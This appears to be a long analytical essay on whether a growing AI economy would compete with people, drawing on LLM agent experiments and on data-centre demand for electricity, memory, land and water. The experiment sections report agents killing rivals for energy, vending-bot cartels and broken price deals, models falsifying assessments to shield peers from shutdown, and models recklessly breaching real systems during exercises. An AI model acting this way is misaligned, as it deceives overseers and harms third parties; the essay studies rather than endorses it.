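India has treated another island in the same territory differently. A few hundred Shompen live in the forests of Great Nicobar, which lies near one of the world's busiest shipping routes. In 2022 the Indian government approved a large port, an airport and a new town there. It says the project will not displace the Shompen, but many anthropologists fear that disease and the loss of forest will destroy them. The Shompen are no more of a threat to India than the Sentinelese, and Indians outnumber both peoples by millions to one. The main difference seems to be that other people have a use for Great Nicobar.

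AIs differ from all these stronger parties in ways that could help or harm people. Settlers could not stop needing farmland, and a species can't quickly change its diet, but engineers can redesign a machine to run on different materials or in a different place. That makes it easier for machines to avoid competing with people, if they have any reason to. But more than a century passed between the Cherokees' agreement in London and their removal, whereas the AI economy could overtake the human one and become far larger within a decade. People would have much less time to learn the machines' goals and respond.

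People also build AIs, whereas neither horses nor the Cherokee created what displaced them. The nearest parallel may be a colony that outgrew the country that founded it. The United States fought Britain twice while it was the weaker of the two, overtook it in total output in the 1870s without another war, and now produces nearly eight times as much. The claim about size would instead predict conflict when the two were near parity. The ocean between them reduced competition for land, and Britain gave way in several disputes. Americans had also inherited much of their language, law and religion from Britain, while it is much less certain that AIs will inherit human values.

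## Experiments with today's AI models

Researchers can put existing AI models into small simulated worlds to see whether the models act as rivals when something is scarce, whether they stop when there is plenty, and whether they favour other AIs over people. Nobody can build a machine economy ten times the size of the human one to see how it treats people.

Most of these experiments use large language models, programs trained to predict text from large amounts of human writing and then to follow instructions. The experimenter describes a situation in words, the model replies with an action, and ordinary software computes the result. Researchers call a model that acts repeatedly in this way an agent. The other agents in these experiments are usually AIs too, so the results are better evidence about competition in general than about how AIs would treat people.

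### Agents that need energy to survive

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents on a grid with energy sources. An agent used 1 unit of energy per turn if it stood still and 2 if it moved, gained 50 by reaching a source, and died when it ran out. It could also give energy away, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The instructions listed these options but did not give the agents a goal.

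When energy was plentiful, agents shared it and reproduced, although GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes attacked other agents. To create extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83% of trials. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials and that GPT-4o attacked in five of them.

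The models may have been playing a part. When the instructions also told GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami took this as a sign that the earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct and not game-playing. But such a large drop after one extra sentence looks more like the model adopting a role to fit the description. The drop could also be due to chance, because with six trials each, a difference that large would arise about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

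Another objection is that the instructions led agents to attack by telling them they could "attack and kill" others for energy. Masumori and Ikegami tried milder wording and got similar results, but attacking was still one of a handful of options. However, five of the eight models had the same options and never attacked.

Of the experiments here, this one also comes closest to testing for open-ended resource-seeking, which instrumental convergence predicts for almost any goal. GPT-4.1-mini agents stayed where they were once they had plenty of energy and could not reproduce any further, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Only GPT-4.1-mini behaved as if it could have enough, although exploring is not the same as hoarding.

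In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) found that scarcity appeared to have the opposite effect. Sixteen copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gathered food, traded and fought on a smaller grid. They attacked each other 76 and 85 times in two games where each agent needed 2 units of food per turn, but only 19 times in a game where each needed 7, mostly because hungry agents died sooner. Attacks made up about 12% of all actions in the easier games and 9% in the harder one.

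Food was scarce even in the easier games. The grid produced at most 24 units per turn, enough for 12 of the 16 agents at 2 units each but only 3 at 7 units each. Pasichnyk also ran a game in which agents needed partners to reproduce, and recorded no attacks. This was a single game with somewhat different rules, but the result fits the game models in which peace depends on how much each side needs the other.

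In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) ran games in which five small models used energy for every piece of text they generated and earned it by answering exam questions. Halving the number of questions had mixed effects. When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three smallest models survived every game, as they had before the cut. In another version, agents could spend 10 units of energy to make a question worthless to everyone, but only one model did so, four times in total.

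Changing the agents' goal affected their behaviour much more than changing the supply. In the standard version, no agent gave energy away when its goal was to maximise its own. When the goal was to maximise the group's total, one agent spent 29% of its turns donating, and agents sometimes ran out of energy after reviving others. This supports the objection that agents mostly follow their instructions, but it isn't very reassuring, because many businesses will instruct their AIs to maximise the business's profit.

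### Using up a shared resource

Agents can compete for inputs without attacking each other. In GovSim, the best-known test of this kind, agents share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the shared resource is capped at 100 units, whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round, and the resource collapses if it falls below 5. A game lasts up to 12 rounds. If five agents each took 10 units a round, the 50 left would grow back to 100. They could take at least 600 units over a full game, compared with 100 if they took everything in the first round.

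Only a small fraction of models sustained the shared resource in GovSim. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures to an inability to reason about long-term consequences, and *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger commercial models succeeded more often. This suggests that some destructive competition will disappear as models improve. But agents in GovSim benefit from their own restraint. An AI that gained more by replacing a forest with solar panels would have no similar reason to preserve the forest, however well it planned.

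*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a later version in which five agents write and vote on their own laws, including laws that expel a member. In the harshest setting, where fishing cannot support all five, the agents readily drafted laws to expel somebody but almost never passed them. The researchers could change how willing the agents were to make such sacrifices, so the result may not hold for models with different instructions or training.

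*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of scarcity with plenty. Four copies of the same model each managed a household's electricity and drew on a shared store. Each copy had instructions to keep its own supply running, along with a warning that heavy use could reduce everybody's later supply. The copies could not communicate. After using their own electricity, the four households together needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per round from the store, which refilled fastest when it was half full.

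In most of the comparison, only the store's refill speed changed. The table shows how far the store was, on average over 24 rounds and ten runs, below the level at which it refills fastest. A shortfall of 100% would mean the store was always empty.

| Demand per round | Fastest possible refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 kWh | 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
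| 11 kWh | 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 11 kWh | 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |
| 16.2 kWh | 13.5 kWh | 63.0% | 63.0% | 71.7% |

None of the models overused the store when it could refill faster than they needed, but all of them did once demand exceeded its maximum refill rate. In the fourth row, the store ended up almost empty in 29 of 30 runs.

The last row matters most for the claim about size. The store could refill almost as fast as in the first row, but the households wanted more, and the models drained it faster than in any other condition. Scarcity depends on demand as well as supply, so a growing machine economy can make a plentiful resource scarce unless it finds new supplies at least as quickly as its demand grows.

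The agents may have planned badly rather than competed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish households with a discount factor of 0.95 per round would have preserved the store. The models' results resembled those of selfish households with a discount factor between 0.90 and 0.92, but poor planning or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. Longer reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall in the fourth row from 45.5% to 10.2%, while the other two models showed no clear improvement. Poor planning therefore seems to explain much of Gemini's behaviour, but perhaps not that of the others.

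### Competing for customers

The company Andon Labs tests AI models by having them run simulated vending machine businesses for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that a model's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs, and that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and finished with just over $8,000 on average. When it competed with other models' machines at the same location, it formed a cartel to fix prices.

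Newer models have behaved similarly. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email each other under pseudonyms. According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, the models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5 ended up with the most money, $11,182 on average.

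Business stories are full of price wars and broken agreements, and the models were scored only on money, so it is hard to know whether they had their own motive to beat their competitors or were playing the part of ruthless shopkeepers. The effect on the competitors is the same either way, and a company that told its AI to maximise profits would be giving it much the same role.

These numbers can also be used to estimate how relative size could matter. If customers always bought from the cheapest of three equal sellers, a seller that cut its price by a cent would make 64 cents per bottle instead of 65 but sell three times as many. A seller that already had ten times as many customers as its rivals combined would still gain by undercutting them. One that had 64 times as many would gain nothing, because the lower profit per bottle would cancel out the extra sales. So the claim about size holds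 for this kind of competition, but only at a ratio well above ten. The contest didn't test it, because the models competed on similar terms.

### Do models favour other AIs over people?

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave five models two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would choose. The items were 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films. When GPT-4 wrote the AI description of a product, the five models preferred it 89% of the time and human judges preferred it 36% of the time. The differences were smaller for papers (78% for models and 61% for humans) and films (70% and 58%).

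GPT-4 might write better descriptions, so Laurito and colleagues counted a preference as bias only if it was stronger in models than in people. But their estimate of human preferences is rough because they used only 13 human judges, six for each kind of item.

Taken at face value, the product figures mean that a seller who wrote their own descriptions would win about 64% of sales to people but only 11% of sales to AIs. If AIs made ten purchases for every one by a person, the seller would win about 16% overall. This disadvantage would grow with the machine economy, even though no AI regarded the seller as a rival. The seller could avoid it by letting a model write the descriptions.

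A later analysis of the same data makes loyalty an unlikely explanation. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested whether models preferred their own writing to that of other models in 21,828 choices. The models chose their own only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. A five-point difference would almost certainly have shown up. Models seem to share a taste for a certain style, whoever wrote the text.

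*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found a similar bias in simulations of hiring. Applicants who used the employer's screening model to write their CVs were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote CVs themselves. Simple changes to the screening reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, in which eleven models wrote cover letters and nine models scored them out of ten. The favourite writer's average advantage was 0.45 points when the evaluators saw only the letter, but the largest advantage was 0.12 points when they also saw the CV. Pagan and colleagues traced most of the preferences to features such as readability and how closely a letter matched the job advertisement. The test included no letters by people,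 so it cannot show whether newer models still prefer AI writing to human writing.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found more dramatic evidence of AI solidarity. All eight models tested sometimes acted to protect another model from being shut down, for example by falsifying its assessment. The lead researcher, Dawn Song, told Fortune that the instructions never mentioned protecting other models (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). Duke University's *I'm Sorry HAL, I Can't Say That* (2026) gives two explanations that don't involve friendship. Models may have absorbed human ideas about loyalty from their training data, or they may be overextending a rule against causing harm.

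The original result and these explanations leave open whether models care more about AIs than about people. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated part of the study but replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad assessment. The four models tested protected people about as much as they protected AIs. This behaviour is still a problem for anyone relying on honest assessments, but the result suggests that AIs would need a reason other than solidarity to form a bloc against people.

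### Harm without rivalry

The clearest case of AI models harming people who weren't their rivals was an accident. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

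Anthropic concluded that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. The organisations whose systems the models entered were within reach of a model trying hard to finish its task, and were not competing with the models for sales, inputs or influence.

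The models did respond to some kinds of information. One recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Another model stopped when it realised the systems were real, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

These models had instructions to carry out an attack, and Anthropic thinks they would be unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use. The incidents are therefore limited evidence about how AIs would behave when doing other work. Newer models may also be more careful. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only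 after saying that they were in a simulation, which this time was true.

A larger machine economy could make this kind of harm more common. If each task has a small chance of injuring a bystander, ten times as many tasks will injure ten times as many bystanders unless the AIs also become more careful.

### Scarcity or relative size?

There is much better evidence that scarcity triggers competition than that relative size does, partly because researchers have tested scarcity more. In the shared-store experiment, identical agents went from using the store sustainably to draining it when supply fell below demand. The evidence that scarcity causes attacks is weaker, since most of Masumori and Ikegami's models never attacked even when they were about to die.

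Hansen and colleagues' experiment came closest to testing relative size, though unintentionally. In the standard version, when each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, three models built up a surplus and the other two ran out in every game. The better-off agents never gave them any energy. In the version that allowed sabotage, the better-off models never used it, and the only saboteur was one of the two that usually ran out. Four acts of sabotage are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits the claim that rich agents ignore poor ones. Being ignored gave the poor agents little protection, because those that ran out of energy were switched off.

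*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* introduces inequality more deliberately, by giving one agent the formal right to take everything left in a shared pool. This makes the agents unequal in legal power, but the one with that right need not be any richer than the others.

Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent test could be adapted to separate size from scarcity. Both agents had 20 units of energy, so killing the other roughly doubled the attacker's supply. If one agent started with 20,000 units instead, killing its neighbour would add only 0.1%. It would probably leave the neighbour alone, but that could be because it wasn't short of energy, not because it was larger. Researchers would also have to make the larger agent use 1,000 times as much energy per turn, so that it was as close to running out as its neighbour. That would be a better model of a machine economy, whose needs grow along with its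 output.

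## What the AI industry competes for now

The machine economy is still tiny and people own all of it, but AI companies already buy large amounts of electricity, memory chips, land and water that other people also want. If a party competed less for inputs as it grew, some sign of that might appear as the industry expands.

### Twelve doublings

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion a month later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Together, these equal about 0.1% of the world's roughly $120 trillion output. Google, Microsoft, Meta and several Chinese companies also sell AI, but they mix it with their other business. Doubling the total to allow for them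 gives about 0.2%, or an output ratio of 0.002.

Growing from the estimated ratio of 0.002 to a ratio of 10 takes log₂(10/0.002) ≈ 12.3 doublings, if the human economy stays the same size. Halving the starting estimate adds only one doubling, so the time required depends much more on the growth rate. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* that Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026. If the whole industry sustained that quarterly rate, it would reach a ratio of 10 in just under six years, compared with about 21 years at 50% a year. Neither figure is a forecast, and OpenAI's revenue had barely changed in the two months before Fortune's report.

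Revenue is also a poor measure of what machines produce. It leaves out free chatbots, the AI that companies run for themselves, and the robots that already weld cars. If a firm pays $1 for work that used to earn a person $20, only the $1 counts, however useful the work is. But revenue also includes money that AI companies pass on to chip makers and power companies, whose output is still mostly the work of people. The true ratio could easily be several times higher or lower than 0.002, which would change the result by two or three doublings.

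The industry's spending is much larger than its sales. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025 and expects them to invest 75% more in 2026. That would be about $700 billion, nearly 0.6% of world output and three times the estimate of AI revenue, although not all of it is for AI. Five of these companies now invest more than the world invests in oil and gas production, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

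Commitments for later years are larger still. Bloomberg puts the total for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $3 trillion, including leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items (The Next Web, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, October 2026). Anthropic has separately committed $900.9 billion, 11 times its yearly revenue, to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Some of that money will go to the same large companies, so the totals overlap. Companies have to secure land, chips and power before they can sell what runs on them, so an industry can compete seriously for inputs while its output is still small.

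### Electricity in the world and in one region

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.7% of world demand. That includes email, video and ordinary business computing as well as AI. The IEA expected them to use 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, about 3% of demand, and its newer outlook raises that to about 1,000 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). These shares are small, but data centres cluster in a few places, where their effects on other users are easiest to see.

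The best-documented place is the area served by PJM, a grid operator for 66 million people in 13 American states and Washington, D.C. At auctions, PJM pays power plant owners to promise that their plants will be available in a future year, and customers eventually pay for this through their bills. The prices below are for one megawatt of capacity for one day and come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

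| Year of supply | Price | Total charges | Spare capacity secured | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | $165 | $10.9 billion | 19.8% | 16.1% |
| 2024/25 | $29 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $270 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329 (capped) | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | $333 (capped) | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325 (capped) | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

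PJM's capacity price rose ninefold in a single auction, though from an unusually low level, and the latest price is only about twice that of 2018/19. The price is now capped, so it doesn't show how high it would otherwise go. According to Utility Dive, PJM's independent market monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion over the first two auctions that used it.

Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) reports that PJM's market monitor attributes $6.3 billion (38%) of the charges in the latest auction to data centres, and $29.4 billion (46%) over the last four. The $6.3 billion is about $95 for each resident of PJM's region, but businesses will pay part of it and long-term contracts protect some customers. Some of the money is for data centres that have not been built, because PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand. Developers often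 apply to connect the same project in several places, so customers may be paying for capacity to serve data centres that will never be built.

In New Jersey, which depends on PJM's markets, average electricity bills were 17% to 20% higher in 2025 than in 2024. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the state's utility regulator, attributes this partly to capacity prices. According to the report, high prices have not produced many new power plants because permits are slow, equipment is scarce, and investors don't know how much of the forecast demand is real or what rules the next auction will have. The latest auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM wanted and brought in only 525 megawatts from new and upgraded plants. Electricity supply can grow in the long run, but in this region it has behaved like a fixed input for several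 years.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame the price rise mainly on the design of PJM's auctions rather than on data centres. They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on AI and energy. Both explanations could be largely right. When supply is this tight, either slightly lower demand or a more generous estimate of supply could prevent most of a price rise, so the shares attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100%.

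### Where data centres have not raised bills

Evidence from other places is more reassuring. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA's full report, Spencer and Singh compared changes in electricity demand with changes in retail electricity prices between 2019 and 2024 in American states, European countries and parts of Asia. They found only a weak relationship, and American states where demand grew faster generally did not have larger price rises.

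A new data centre can lower other customers' electricity prices, because much of what people pay for electricity is the fixed cost of power plants and lines. If a grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, those costs add 10 cents to the price of each kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 200 million kilowatt-hours and the grid has spare capacity, they add only 8.3 cents. If the grid needs new plants and lines to serve the data centre, the saving can disappear.

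Texas is a good example, because it has attracted many data centres and is also quickly adding solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. In March 2026, traders there were buying power for delivery up to 2030 at roughly flat prices. Spencer and Singh caution that traders may simply doubt that all the planned data centres will be built.

The study's comparison across states also doesn't control for fuel prices or taxes, and statewide averages can hide local effects. Its data end in 2024, before PJM's first year of high capacity prices began in June 2025. The study is good evidence that growth in demand need not raise bills, but it doesn't cover the clearest case in which growth probably did raise them.

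Data centre companies have also paid for new supply. They signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, and the electricity covered by their renewable contracts now equals almost half of data centres' electricity use. Their agreements with developers of small nuclear reactors grew from 25 to 45 gigawatts during 2025, although the first of these reactors won't run until about 2030. Contracts with existing power plants help less because they can leave less electricity for other customers.

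Governments are also changing the terms on which large users get electricity. Ireland increasingly requires new ones to bring their own generation. Virginia will have a separate class of charges for them from January 2027, and Hydro-Québec has proposed charging data centres about twice what other large customers pay. In March 2026, several technology companies promised the White House that they would protect other consumers from higher prices. Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's market monitor, thinks they can't keep that promise under PJM's present rules and wants separate auctions for data centres. In November, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reported that the monitor and state consumer advocates were asking PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centres from the forecast.

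### Memory chips, land and water

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips to move data faster. The IEA says a shortage developed in late 2025 or early 2026 and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. The same factories make memory for phones and laptops, and a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes roughly three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Shop prices for computer memory more than doubled in late 2025. That December, the American manufacturer Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply larger customers. People building home computers had to pay more because they needed the same factories as AI companies, even though they were no threat to those companies.

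Disputes over land often divide people who own a site from those who live near it. In Prince William County, Virginia, many homeowners agreed to sell to data centre developers for far more than their land was worth as farmland. Their eagerness to sell fits the economic models in which rising land values benefit owners. Neighbours who had nothing to sell still had a legal right to object, and they went to court. In August 2025 a judge cancelled the county's permission for the project, which covered about 2,100 acres beside a Civil War battlefield.

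Data centres use little of America's water overall, but sometimes a large share of a local supply. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, less than half a day's supply from the country's public water systems. But in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large data centre in August 2025 after residents objected to its use of water and power. The developer then switched to an air-cooled design, which needs far less water but more electricity.

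### Does the pressure ease as the industry grows?

According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, but AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Electricity use rose because people used AI more and because new uses, such as video and agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

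AI would have to become far more energy-efficient before a machine economy ten times the size of the human one could run on today's grids. If AI uses a third of data centres' electricity, or about 160 terawatt-hours a year, an AI industry 5,000 times as large would need 800,000 terawatt-hours a year at the same efficiency, about 28 times the world's current electricity use.

A constant rate of growth also becomes harder to accommodate as the industry's share rises. Data centres' electricity use is on course to double in five years, or grow by about 14% a year. Because they use only 1.7% of the world's electricity, this growth adds about 0.25% to world demand each year, while supply grows by roughly 3%. If they used a fifth of all electricity and still grew by 14% a year, they would take roughly the entire increase in supply. Data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024,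 and people there used their influence to relieve the pressure by having new connections restricted.

In PJM's area, the share of charges that the monitor attributes to data centres fell from about 49% in the three earlier auctions to 38% in the latest, but supply remained tight. The price was at its cap and the shortage was slightly worse than the year before. PJM expects data centre demand to grow by up to 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). The region's total peak demand in 2026 was forecast at 156 gigawatts.

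Growth helps in one way, because a richer industry can pay for power plants that nobody else would build. But the equipment for those plants can then become scarce. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and there are now too few turbines for everyone who wants to build a power plant.

Richer buyers are also less sensitive to price. Most of a data centre's cost is computing equipment, and electricity is only a small part. If electricity were 10% of the total, doubling its price would raise costs by only 10%, and the owner would probably keep buying, while a household on a tight budget would have to cut back. This is the one-sided competition of the ecological model, in which the same loss barely affects the larger party but ruins the smaller one.

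The pressure on other users has risen where demand outgrew supply and stayed low where builders kept up with demand. There is no sign yet that growth in the industry reduces this pressure. But the industry's output ratio is 0.002, so this evidence bears only on the claim's prediction about the early stages of growth, not on what would happen once machines had overtaken people.

### Computing in orbit

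Noah Smith wants AI growth to move to orbit, because data centres there could have nearly constant sunlight and would need no farmland or river water. The start-up Starcloud put a satellite carrying one of Nvidia's data centre chips into orbit in November 2025 and ran a small language model on it. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites in early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. These are tests and proposals, and they have not noticeably reduced the load on Earth's power grids.

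Moving even a few years of data centre growth into orbit would be an enormous job. The IEA projects that data centres will use 465 terawatt-hours more electricity a year in 2030 than in 2025, equivalent to 53 gigawatts running continuously. If each kilowatt required 10 kilograms of satellite, which is optimistic, the satellites would weigh 530,000 tonnes and take 5,300 flights of a rocket that could carry 100 tonnes. Launching them would cost about $800 billion at $1,500 a kilogram, roughly the lowest price in recent years. It would cost about $106 billion at $200 a kilogram, a price that Google's researchers think might be possible by the mid-2030s and would make orbit competitive.

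Building in orbit would also not ease the shortage of memory chips, because factories on Earth would still have to make them. Cheap orbital sites could hold down rents on Earth, but the rockets and satellites they depend on are still under development.

### Owners, customers and AIs acting for themselves

Today's competition is between groups of people. When a data centre outbids a factory for electricity, people rather than an AI have decided to buy it, and the data centre's owners and customers gain. Some of the households whose bills rise may also use the AI or own shares in the company through a pension fund.

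Competition for physical resources would be much the same if AIs acted for themselves. Two users still couldn't consume the same megawatt, and a new power line would still take years to build. An AI that earned a great deal from each unit of electricity would care as little about its price as today's companies do.

The limits on today's AI companies might not apply to a much larger AI economy. These companies need permits, customers and loans, and could lose any of them. Utility Dive reports that local opposition has already led to some major projects being cancelled, and that states are considering new taxes and moratoriums. The IEA says data centres now cost too much for companies to finance from their own funds, so growth would slow if investors lost confidence. An AI that owned its chips and power plants and traded mainly with other AIs would be much harder to stop through political opposition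 or a lack of funding.

AIs acting for themselves could also be easier to live beside in one respect, because a machine economy that mostly served other machines would have less reason to build near people. Many of today's data centres are close to cities because their customers are there and want quick answers.
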